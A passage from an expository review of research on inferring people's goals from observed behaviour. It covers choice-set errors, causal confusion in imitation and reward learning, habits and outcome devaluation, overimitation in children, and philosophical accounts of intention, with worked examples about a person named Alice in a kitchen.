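These problems are hard to study because researchers rarely know what limits real people are following. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody knows the exact constraints human drivers obey, so their benchmark adds invented constraints to simulated environments and trains software to produce the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry could check their answer for real people because they knew where the obstacle was. Most of the other results show that methods can recover limits from software trained to respect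 them, which is weaker evidence about people. Liu, Luo and colleagues also propose estimating a range of possible constraints instead of a single one, so a robot could at least detect when its estimate was uncertain.

### Mistakes about what the person could have done

All these methods compare what someone did with what they could have done. Steinhardt and Evans's warning about misjudging a person's abilities applies here, but people may also fail to notice an option they had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in bright packaging after overlooking a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will infer that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

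Freedman and colleagues use Jeon and colleagues' formula for treating behaviour as a choice among options, but give the person and the robot different lists. The person chooses the best option on their own list, and the robot interprets that choice using the list it assumes they had. The robot can detect that its list is wrong only if the person picks something that isn't on it.

They simulated these errors in four grids containing lava. The table shows the average reward the robot lost compared with a robot that used the correct list. A negative number means the error happened to help.

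| Where the best option was | The robot's list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Left out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Added options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Did both | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Added options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Did both | 2.06 |

The typical error was harmless, with a median loss of 0 in every row. The average in the last row is large because of a few disastrous cases, the worst of which had a loss of 24.7. In these cases, the robot can conclude the opposite of the truth.

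Suppose Alice is carrying heavy pots to the kitchen sink and a stair gate blocks the short route. She can go through the hall or take an even longer route through the garden, and she sensibly chooses the hall. A robot whose model leaves out the gate and the garden route sees her choose the longest route on its list, and infers that she likes carrying heavy pots a long way.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a longer list of options, because a longer list is more likely to include the bad ones that the person rejected. Adding the garden would help here. But a longer list is also more likely to include things the person couldn't do, which is how the gate caused trouble. Most of the simulations used randomly chosen lists, so they don't show how often each kind of error occurs with real people.

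### Infants and an adult with busy hands

Some psychologists think people start to take account of others' options before they can talk. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested this in 2002 with 14-month-old infants. An adult switched on a lamp by touching it with their forehead, while their hands were either free or holding a blanket around their body. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) report in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* that 69% of the infants copied the head touch a week later if the adult's hands had been free, but only 21% did if they had been busy.

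In both conditions, the adult never used their hands on the lamp. Gergely and colleagues argued that infants interpreted this differently depending on whether the adult could have used them. If the adult's hands were free, infants would infer that the adult must have had a reason to use their head. If the hands were busy, they would infer that the adult had no choice, which left the infants free to use their own hands.

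Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed a simpler explanation. An adult wrapped tightly in a blanket looks strange, which may distract infants from the head touch. The researchers first repeated the original experiment and got a similar result, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were busy. In a new condition, the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up so that the infants could get used to it. The hands were just as busy, but 11 of 15 infants copied the head touch. If infants had been reasoning about the adult's options, the warm-up should have made it even clearer that the hands weren't available.

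Beisert and colleagues also tried to distract infants by putting red smiley faces beside the lamp while the adult's hands were free. Eight of 15 copied the head touch, a rate not significantly different from that in either original condition. The evidence that distraction reduces copying is therefore weaker than the evidence that familiarity restores it.

A third explanation, from Markus Paulus and colleagues, is that infants copy movements that match their own. Infants who lean forward to touch a lamp with their head have to put both hands on the table for balance, and the adult did the same only when the adult's hands were free. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that other explanations fit Paulus and colleagues' results. Beisert and colleagues' warm-up condition also counts against this account, because infants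 copied the head touch even though the adult's hands were under the blanket rather than on the table.

Heimann and colleagues later tested 63 children in a laboratory, at home or at day care. About half of the laboratory group and 42% of the others copied the head touch after a delay, but it made no significant difference whether the adult's hands were visible. This counts against the original finding, though not decisively. Only ten children in the laboratory saw the adult's hands uncovered, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Unlike the adult in the original experiment, the adults also didn't pretend to be cold, so the children may not have realised that the covered hands were busy.

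## Telling goals from habits and coincidences

The infants who watched an adult switch on a lamp had to decide whether an odd movement was part of what the adult was trying to do. The same question applies to almost every detail in ordinary video. When Alice pours away boiling water, the window above the sink fogs up. She also runs the cold tap as she pours. Her parents always did this because boiling water could soften the plastic waste pipe in their house, but Alice's pipe is metal.

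A learner could mistake the fogged window or the cold tap for part of Alice's objective. The fogged window is a coincidence, since it accompanies the draining but has nothing to do with why she pours. Researchers use the term causal confusion for mistaking something that accompanies a behaviour for its cause or goal. Running the cold tap is a habit, because she turns it on every time even though it no longer protects anything.

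### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer trains a neural network to copy a human driver. The training images show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, learns to brake for pedestrians. Both match the recordings closely, but only the second drives well.

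An invented example shows how the first network could look so good. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames out of every 200, and the light is on in each frame if the driver was braking in the previous one. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and in the first frame after braking, when the light is still on. It matches the driver in the other 198 frames, or 99% of the time. When the rule controls the car on the road, the light is off at the start, so the car never brakes.

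De Haan and colleagues tested this in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave some of them an extra input showing the demonstrator's previous action. In the games, this was a number in the corner of the screen. The networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, these networks predicted the demonstrator's moves in unseen recordings better than the others, but scored worse when they played.

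De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results from Dequan Wang and colleagues that show the same pattern. Two networks learned to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, and one of them also received the car's recent path.

| | With the car's recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the demonstrator (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
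| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

These figures don't directly show that the first network was repeating its own past movements, and the number of collisions varied widely. The Atari evidence is stronger because the researchers added the misleading input themselves.

Vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction into robot movements, still have related problems. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes how robot policies can learn to depend on the camera angle, background or lighting, and offers a training method that reduces the resulting drop in performance without eliminating it. *What Matters, When?* (2026) also treats sensitivity to irrelevant visual content as an unsolved problem in these models.

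### What an intervention would show

A small diagram explains why the light predicts braking so well. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

```
pedestrian before  --->  pedestrian now  --->  driver brakes now
       |
       v
driver braked before  --->  light on now
```

No arrow runs from the light to the brake. The two go together because both depend on whether there was a pedestrian a moment earlier. An observer could find this out by switching the light on at random moments and watching the driver. With the numbers above,

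P(driver brakes | light on) = 19/20 = 95%

P(driver brakes | do(light on)) = 10%

The term "do" means that someone sets the light, whatever the driver is doing. The driver ignores the light and brakes as often as usual. A recording supplies the probability that the driver brakes when the light is observed to be on, but the learner needs the probability that the driver brakes when someone has switched it on. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner that correctly predicts the response to every such intervention must also have the right causal diagram.

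Statisticians have methods for inferring causes from recorded data alone, but these can fail badly here. One standard test asks whether a feature still helps to predict an action after accounting for the previous step. De Haan and colleagues tried it on a simulated car with two features that influenced the demonstrator and one that didn't. All three were strongly related to the action, sharing between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with it. After accounting for the previous step, each shared less than 0.03 bits, so the test would have rejected the true causes along with the false one. The true causes followed exactly from the previous step, so they added nothing new. The test could fail in the same way on recordings of a kitchen, because much of a kitchen is equally predictable from one frame to the next.

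To identify a person's goal, an observer has to work out which of an action's results the person wanted. Pouring a pot of boiled pasta into a colander drains the pasta and also fogs the window, so ordinary video clips of it are consistent with either goal.

| Situation | If Alice wants drained pasta | If she wants a fogged window |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary evening | She pours | She pours |
| Someone fogs the window before she starts | She pours | She has no reason to pour |
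| Someone opens the window so it can't fog | She pours | She has no reason to pour |

Natural variation sometimes allows a similar test. If Alice still drains her pasta all summer, when the open window prevents fog, an observer can rule out fog as her goal without intervening. Footage from many kitchens and seasons is useful for this reason. But more footage won't show whether she wants to drain the pasta or make steam, because pouring away boiling water always does both. Variation can also mislead when its cause also affects behavior. Alice may open the window only when she is cooking for guests, and pour more carefully on those days.

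### Testing the possible causes

De Haan and colleagues used interventions to repair their confused networks. An image with n separate features has 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or about a billion for the 30 features they used in Pong. To avoid testing every set, they trained a single network to imitate the demonstrator using any subset of the features, then tried different subsets and estimated how much each feature helped or hurt.

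One way to judge a subset is to let the network act and record its total reward. In the two control tasks, this identified the true causes after tens of attempts. In Pong and one other game, it raised the score to that of a comparable network without the misleading number. The other way is to ask the demonstrator what they would do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. This helped in the control tasks but not in the Atari games.

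Neither approach transfers easily to recordings of Alice. The first needs a score for each attempt, and if developers had a reliable score for what Alice wants, they wouldn't have to infer it from video. The second needs Alice to be available for questions. The first approach is more practical for tasks where people can easily agree on what counts as success. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book out sideways or upwards, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement happened more often in front of a particular background colour. One method traced the robot's failures to demonstrations of the sideways pull in front of a white background. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded 84% of the time. A competing method attributed the failures to the book on top, which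 the robot should have been paying attention to.

### Rewards that predict preferences and still fail

Learning a reward function instead of copying actions doesn't avoid causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied software that learns from comparisons. It receives pairs of trajectories, with the better one in each pair labeled, and fits a reward function that makes those labels likely under the Boltzmann model.

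The labels came from a known reward, so the results don't depend on whether people make good judgements. The software trained on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. The researchers then tested it on new comparisons and trained a robot to maximize the learned reward.

| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
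| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the training examples for the feeding task, the spoon was in front of the person's face, so a smaller distance to the mouth meant a better attempt. Let d be the spoon's position in centimeters relative to the mouth, positive in front and negative behind. A sensible reward would be −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. The software learned something closer to −d. The two rewards are identical in front of the face, but 10 cm behind the mouth, −|d| is −10 and −d is +10. The robot therefore tried to move the spoon behind the person's head.

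In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun, because fast movement had been slightly more common in good attempts. The learned rewards gave higher scores to the bad behaviour than to the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward, so poor training of the robot doesn't explain the failures. The rewards were wrong in situations that the comparisons hardly covered, and a robot that searches for high reward tends to find those situations.

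Hidden information made the results worse. In one version of the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4% when the software couldn't observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a simulated task with a coincidence like the one involving Alice's window. An agent carries a glass of water to a goal and stops. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so in successful attempts still water coincides with reaching the goal. Software can then learn to reward still water, which the agent can produce by stopping anywhere.

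To remedy this, Chen and colleagues choose new comparisons where the software's uncertainty is especially high and ask a person to judge them. This raised the average score from 12.9 to 18.1 in the simplest task and from 8.7 to 17.7 in one with lava in the way, but it made little difference in two of the other four. With only five runs per task, the evidence that it works is only suggestive. The method also needs unusual examples, such as an agent standing still in the wrong place, and recordings of competent people contain few of these.

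These results are a reason to be cautious about the earlier reward models that estimate progress from video. High accuracy on new clips shows that a model can assess behaviour like that in its data, but not what a robot will do when it optimizes for the model's score. Several of those models helped robots succeed, which is more reassuring, at least for the tasks their developers tried.

### Starting conditions and gaze

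A less demanding intervention is to vary how a task begins. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) propose randomizing the starting state and then letting the demonstrator work undisturbed. In Alice's kitchen, this could mean changing how much water is in the pot, where the colander is, and whether the window is already fogged. Their algorithm keeps an input only if something about the starting state is statistically related both to that input and to what the demonstrator does soon afterwards. They prove that, under their assumptions, the algorithm never discards a true cause. They tested it on two simple simulated systems, and identifying separate features would be much harder in a real kitchen. The method also can't be applied to existing video.

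Sometimes the best remedy is to ignore a misleading sensor reading. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) includes a simulated four-legged robot in a maze where wind disturbs its compass. Ordinary imitation methods rely on the compass and steer the robot into walls when the wind changes. Causal methods ignore the compass and use position and joint angles. In a home, the difficulty is finding out which inputs are misleading in this way.

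The demonstrator's eyes may help with that. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked while they played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. For each frame, the software builds a map of where the person was looking, including fainter marks for the moments just before and after. Training then minimises

total error = error in copying the action + λ × error in matching the gaze map

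where λ sets how much the gaze counts. This pushes the network to respond to the parts of the image that the person looked at. The finished network doesn't need gaze data. On average, it scored 13% higher than ordinary imitation in the normal games, and 27% higher when the screen displayed the previous action. In the driving simulator, it did about 8% better on both familiar and new routes.

The method assumes that where people look depends only on what matters for the task. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that people get distracted, and they discarded recordings in which this happened. They also note that the method isn't designed to stop a network from repeating its own past actions. In the kitchen, the steam and the pasta are in the same place, so the direction of Alice's gaze doesn't show which one she is looking at. When software estimates gaze from a video, as in most of Wu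 and colleagues' recordings, that gaze may also be less useful for correcting mistakes about the video.

These remedies all try to find what causes the demonstrator's actions, but those causes aren't always part of the demonstrator's goal. If the sight of the sink makes Alice reach for the cold tap out of habit, a perfect causal method will correctly identify the sink as a cause, and a robot that copies her will run the tap.

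### Making the result worthless

Psychologists can test whether an action depends on the value of its result. Researchers first train a rat to press a lever for food. They then make the food worthless to the rat, by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the food with nausea, and give the rat the lever again. No food arrives during this test, so the rat can't learn from pressing that the food has lost its value. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that rats with moderate training press less, while rats with extensive training often carry on. Researchers call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit.

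In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues ran a version of this outcome-devaluation test in a campus cinema. They gave 98 people each a box of popcorn, either an hour or a week old, and showed them 15 minutes of film trailers. Another 60 people got fresh or stale popcorn in a meeting room while watching music videos. Everyone reported how often they usually ate popcorn at the cinema. The table shows how much more of the box people ate when the popcorn was fresh, in percentage points.

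| Usual popcorn habit | In the cinema | In the meeting room |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 11 |
| Moderate | 20 | 17 |
| Strong | 10 (not statistically significant) | 23 |

People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else, but in the cinema they ate about 63% of the box whether the popcorn was fresh or stale. In the meeting room, they ate much less of the stale popcorn. A second experiment with 89 people took place entirely in the cinema, and a handle on the box determined which hand they ate with. Those with strong habits ate at least as much stale popcorn as fresh with their usual hand, but 13 points less with the other one.

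The study suggests that an observer could watch someone finish a box of stale popcorn and wrongly conclude that they liked it. The evidence is moderate. A 10-point difference is still a difference, the key results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.043 and 0.029), and people rated their own habits. Still, boredom alone can't easily explain why changing the room or the hand people ate with had an effect.

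Researchers have found it hard to create such habits in the laboratory. In one of de Wit and colleagues' experiments, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would get no more shocks. If practice creates habits, the second group should have kept pressing the useless pedal more often than the first, but it didn't. Four other experiments also failed to show that longer training produced stronger habits, including two that repeated the only earlier study to find this effect in people.

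*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many apparent habits in this kind of experiment may occur because people still value the reward. In several studies, people earned snacks by pressing keys and then ate one until they were full. Those who kept pressing for it may have wanted to take it home. The 2026 study used money instead of snacks and turned one of the rewards into a loss. Of 107 students, 71 changed their behaviour sharply and 36 changed it less. Those who changed less also tended to rate the losing outcome as more pleasant, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions. The correlation between ratings and behaviour was modest, at 0.32, so the ratings don't account for everyone's behaviour. Three days of training produced no more habitual behaviour than one.

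These failures don't show that people lack habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which practice produced habitual errors, but only when people had very little time to respond. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* suggests habits may take weeks or months to become measurably stronger. In that study, more practice made actions feel more automatic but didn't make people more likely to repeat them once they were no longer useful. If time pressure brings out habits, video of people hurrying through a paid shift may show more habitual actions than video of a slow demonstration.

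A simple test would be to remind Alice that her pipe is metal and see whether she still runs the cold tap. But she may continue because she doesn't trust the pipe, or because the cold water keeps the steam off her face. The snack experiments suggest that the observer also has to confirm that the result of running the tap is worthless to her, which video alone will rarely show.

### Steps that children copy and chimpanzees skip

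An observer could copy only the steps that serve the visible goal. Chimpanzees seem to do something like this, while children often don't. In a 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, a demonstrator got a reward out of a puzzle box using both necessary and unnecessary steps. When the box was opaque, chimpanzees copied all the steps, about as often as children do, according to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*. When the box was transparent and they could see which steps did nothing, they tended to skip those steps. Children aged 3 and 4 copied everything even when the box was transparent.

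Psychologists call copying useless steps overimitation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that later studies have found it in adults and across cultures, but not in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans. One explanation is that children mistakenly think the extra steps help. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* describes some support for this. Children copied a useless step less often when the adult used a different tool for it, perhaps because using the same tool for everything makes every step look useful.

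The rival explanation is that children copy the extra steps for social reasons, because they think that is how people are supposed to do the task or because they want to get on with the demonstrator. Clinking glasses before drinking, for example, is a social custom, and a child who treated it as a failed attempt to open something would misunderstand it. Both explanations may be partly right. The dual-process study found that children copied friendly and unfriendly adults equally at first, but came to prefer the friendly one's method once they knew there was more than one way to do the task.

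A robot that skipped apparently useless steps would save Alice some cold water, but it would also carry the pot straight across the rug, despite her promise to her flatmate. Chimpanzees skipped steps only when they could see what each one did. By that standard, a robot should also hesitate to skip running the cold tap, because the pipe is out of sight under the sink. Copying every step is safer when the steps take little effort and their purpose is hidden, but it reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes as well as their courtesies.

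### Whether habits still carry information about goals

Habits could still help someone learn objectives from recordings, since they may have begun as choices. Neal and colleagues themselves think that habits usually begin when people repeat an action that gets them something they want. If so, Alice's habits could summarize what has worked for her over the years, and in some ways be a better guide to her objectives than what she happens to do on one evening. Many habits also still serve a goal. Someone who always turns pan handles away from the edge of the stove without thinking about it is still preventing burns. The devaluation test shows whether an action currently depends on its result, not whether the result is still useful.

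This reply is right that habits carry some information, but an observer can easily overestimate how much. If Alice chose a detour once and has repeated it out of habit, many clips of it provide about as much evidence as one. In the earlier calculation with β at 1, all the clips together would raise the belief that she cares about the rug from 50% to only 73%. Her reasons may also have changed. If there is a 30% chance that she has stopped caring since she chose the route, the belief that she cares today is 0.73 × 0.7, or about 51%, close to the original 50%.

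The popcorn eaters are a real example of this gap. Those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema had probably enjoyed it there in the past, but they liked the popcorn in front of them no more than anyone else did.

People acquire some habits without choosing them for what they achieve. Alice copied the cold tap from her parents and may not have known about the pipe until years later. Overimitation suggests that people pick up many steps this way, without first learning what the steps do. Alice's habit could be evidence of what her parents wanted, or of what someone before them wanted.

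A change of surroundings makes habits easier to detect. Neal and colleagues cite studies in which people who moved house seemed freer to act on their goals because the old cues were gone. If Alice moves and soon stops running the tap, she was probably running it out of habit. If she checks under the new sink first, she probably still cares about the pipe. But footage from a new kitchen shows more trial and error at first and more habit later.

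## Whether a short clip shows a step or the end it serves

Suppose an observer has ruled out habit and coincidence and knows that Alice is acting to bring about some result. Her action may have several results, one leading to the next, and a clip usually ends before the last. In another recording, Alice fills a kettle and switches it on, and the clip ends when the water boils. She may want boiling water, a cup of tea, or ten minutes at the table with her flatmate.

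In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gives the example of a man who moves his arm up and down. In doing so he works a pump, refills the water supply of a house and poisons the people who live there, because someone has contaminated the source. Anscombe concludes that this is one action with several descriptions.

Asking "why?" puts the descriptions of the man's action in order. In the version in *Intention*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is moving his arm because he is pumping, and he is pumping because he is refilling the supply. Each answer describes the same action more broadly. An answer can also refer to something that has not happened yet, and then it expresses only the intention with which he acts. A camera at the pump would record the arm and the water, but the deaths would come later and somewhere else. Anscombe herself sees a difficulty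 in saying when the man does the poisoning.

The man may not know about the poison, in which case he refills the supply intentionally but doesn't poison anyone intentionally. *Anscombe's Intention*, God and the Good Life's introduction to the book, gives the simpler case of someone who means to throw a baseball in the air but breaks a window. A recording of the man pumping would look the same whether or not he knew about the poison.

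### The surgeon and the sadist

Jacob and Jeannerod (2005), in *The Motor Theory of Social Cognition*, doubt that anyone can work out other people's intentions just by mentally rehearsing their movements. In their example, Dr Jekyll, a surgeon, removes an appendix from an anaesthetised patient. As Mr Hyde, he makes the same cut with the same scalpel in a victim who is awake. Jacob (2008), in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, explains the example by distinguishing a motor intention, which guides the hand, from the prior intention it serves. The same motor intention can serve opposite prior intentions. For example, pressing a switch turns a light on or off depending on whether it is already on.

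In *Intentions in the Brain*, Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015) reply that the way Hyde reaches for the scalpel might reveal his intention. They cite an experiment in which people extended their middle and ring fingers further when grasping a bottle to pour from it than when grasping it to move, throw or pass it. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) recorded 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to pour from it or to drink. Software correctly identified the purpose from the reach and grasp alone in 92.3% of cases.

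People watching videos of the same movements did much worse, judging no better than chance across 256 clips. When Cavallo and colleagues selected 100 clips that a model predicted would be easy, viewers were right 68% of the time. In *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics Presented in Naturalistic Settings* (Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius, 2021), 50 online viewers watched more ordinary scenes of someone at a table about to drink from a cup or move it. They were right 47% of the time on average, slightly below chance.

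Movements therefore contain some information about what comes next, though people make little use of it and software may need precise motion capture to find it. This information probably exists because the hand is preparing for its next movement, and pouring needs a different grip from drinking. Jekyll and Hyde both go on to make the same cut, so their earlier movements are unlikely to reveal their different aims. Similarly, Alice's grip on the kettle may show that she is about to pour, but probably not whether the tea is for her or for a guest.

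### Boiling water or tea

The kettle clip gives an observer no way to choose between a reward for boiling water and a reward for tea. Suppose tea is worth 10 to Alice and arrives four steps after the water boils. With γ at 0.95, the prospect of tea is worth 10 × 0.95⁴, or about 8.1, at the moment of boiling. Someone who wanted only boiling water, and valued it at 8.1, would put the same value on every action up to that moment, provided that boiling water is the only way to get tea. The two rewards then give the clip the same probability for any β, so

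P(tea | clip) / P(boiling water | clip) = P(tea) / P(boiling water)

The clip doesn't change the observer's odds, and neither would a thousand more clips that end at the boil. RLSP had a related difficulty when run on the assumption that a person had been active for only a step or two.

A robot that mistakenly learned a reward for boiling water, rather than for Alice having tea, would boil water even when she already had a cup of tea in her hand. It would also have no reason to make tea once the water had boiled. To find out which reward is right, someone can give Alice tea made elsewhere and see whether she still boils water.

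| Situation | If Alice wants boiling water | If she wants tea |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary afternoon | She boils the kettle | She boils the kettle |
| Her flatmate hands her a cup of tea | She boils the kettle | She has no reason to |
| The tea has run out | She boils the kettle | She has no reason to |
| There is already a pan of boiling water | She has no reason to | She has no reason to |

It matters which result someone supplies. As the last row shows, supplying the step itself doesn't distinguish the two rewards, because Alice leaves the kettle alone either way. The empty tea tin corresponds to Anscombe's condition that someone who does P in order that Q can't be acting with that intention if they accept that P won't bring about Q.

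If Alice takes the cup and leaves the kettle alone, the observer learns only that boiling the kettle was a step towards having the drink. She may want tea in particular, anything hot, or her flatmate's company, and testing each possibility requires a different substitute. If she boils the kettle anyway, she may be doing it out of habit, or she may enjoy making tea as well as drinking it.

These substitutions are common in homes, but collections of short clips are likely to miss them. When Alice's flatmate makes the tea, no clip shows Alice boiling water, and a clip of her drinking tea doesn't show that she skipped a step. To notice the missing step, an observer needs a record of what she usually does.

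Whether an action is a step or an end affects how someone should help the person doing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if the person likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if the person dislikes vegetables and eats them only for health reasons.

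### Many short clips or one long record

Steinhardt and Evans list three things that observers can misjudge about a person: the actions available to them, the information they have, and their long-term plans. Examples of the first two include the pilot's reflex and the closed cafe. Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who takes a drug widely known not to work. This person may believe in the drug, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. In another example, someone keeps forgetting their passwords, and software infers that they like resetting them.

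Plans are harder to judge because the evidence can stretch over weeks. Steinhardt and Evans simulated someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that treated the person as rational apart from random errors gave a very high probability that they didn't care about the task. When they finished it on day nine, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that they didn't care. Anyone with a recording of only the first six days would need the right model of procrastination to avoid the mistake.

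Long recordings of one person are rare, but short recordings of many people are plentiful. Economists call the first kind of data panel data and the second repeated cross-sections, which are a poor guide to individuals. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with polls that question different voters each time. If support for a candidate rises by two points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to the candidate, or 6% may have switched to them and 4% away. Similarly, two people recorded doing different things may have different plans or be at different stages of the same plan.

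Suppose a collection contains thousands of clips that begin just after a kettle has boiled. In 60% of them the person makes tea, in 30% they cook pasta and in 10% they fill a hot-water bottle. An observer who sees that Alice's kettle has just boiled, and knows nothing else about her, can reasonably be 60% confident that she is making tea. This estimate is useful, and short clips of many people are enough to provide it. But the figure would be the same whether everyone made tea 60% of the time or 60% of people always made tea and the rest never did, so it doesn't show how often Alice herself makes tea.

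Internet companies have long records of individuals, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that these records consistently have the same gaps. They might show a student reading course notes most days, but are less likely to show the exam or the internship that followed. Such records capture the means much better than the ends. A camera worn only during paid shifts would have the same bias, because it would record the work but not what the wages pay for.

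### Ninety-nine dull days

Software can settle on a wrong theory of a person's objective even with a complete record of their activity. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who does boring tasks for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that the person enjoys boring tasks makes only one wrong prediction, on day 100. A theory that identifies the goal and how the tasks lead to it would predict every day correctly if its details were right, but small errors in them could make it wrong on more than one day. Software that keeps whichever theory predicts better would then keep the theory that the person enjoys boring tasks.

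They consider the objection to their own example that a student preparing for an exam doesn't study as a person would for fun. The student may, for instance, skip interesting chapters that won't be tested and practise the questions they get wrong. A model with information about the exam could predict these details, and would do better on a measure such as the log-score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to what happened.

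Some invented numbers show how large this advantage has to be. Suppose the wrong model gives the boring task a probability of 99% every day, including day 100. Its log-score is

99 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 = −5.6

Suppose the right model predicts the change on day 100 but predicts the daily routine with slightly less confidence, assigning a probability of 94% to each day's actual behaviour. Its score is 100 × ln 0.94, or −6.2, which is worse than the other model's. At 95%, its score would be −5.1, which is better. The objection therefore succeeds if modelling the goal correctly improves the everyday predictions enough to outweigh the model's other errors.

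Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable but answer it with an example from language modelling. Linguists describe sentences as trees, in which phrases contain smaller phrases. Yet models that predicted each word from the words just before it scored better than models built around trees. The tree structure mattered mostly in unusual sentences, so getting it right hardly affected the average score.

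The comparison is a fair warning, but it is less discouraging now than in 2017. Today's language models don't have grammar trees built in either, yet they handle long, nested sentences well after training on enough text. Software that watches people might likewise learn to represent distant goals if its recordings are long enough to include them. More clips of the first 99 days wouldn't help. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the person's goal and concentrating on getting those right. One such prediction is what the person would do if offered a short cut, which the cup of tea test also examines.

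### How people work out the steps in a plan

People are good at inferring the parts of a plan, at least in simple settings. In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model*, Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015) showed 29 adults the paths of workers in a warehouse with nine items and three delivery points. Each job had one or more lists of items to collect. Workers could also pick up other items on the way if this added no steps, so passing an item didn't prove that it was on a list. Participants saw eight paths for each job and had to infer how many lists there were and what was on them.

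The researchers' model assumes that a worker heads for each subgoal in turn and usually takes an efficient route. For a path s and a list of subgoals g, it calculates

P(s | g) = Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, current subgoal)

and moves on to the next subgoal when the worker reaches the current one. It also favours explanations in which several paths share a list. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.973 with the participants' answers. A version that interpreted each path separately managed only 0.644, and a rule that put every item on a worker's path on the list managed 0.495.

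A detour to an item is strong evidence that the worker wanted it. Passing an item on the shortest path is not direct evidence, but several such paths together can still show that the worker wanted it. If half of the equally short routes pass item 3, a worker choosing among them at random would pass it on all of eight trips only once in 256 times. In one job where every path was efficient, participants correctly inferred that there were two lists, one with item 1 and the other with item 3.

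In a simulation, a helper used the same model to guess which item a worker still needed and fetched it. After seeing only a few complete paths, it helped almost as much as a helper that already knew the lists.

Nakahashi and colleagues describe their scenarios as extremely simple compared with real behaviour. Their participants also had an easier task than a viewer of the kettle clip, because they could see where each path ended and work back to the steps. The helper had to interpret unfinished paths, but it had already seen finished paths to the same destinations. Even then, its best answer was that the worker wanted item 7, and nothing in the warehouse could show what the item was for.

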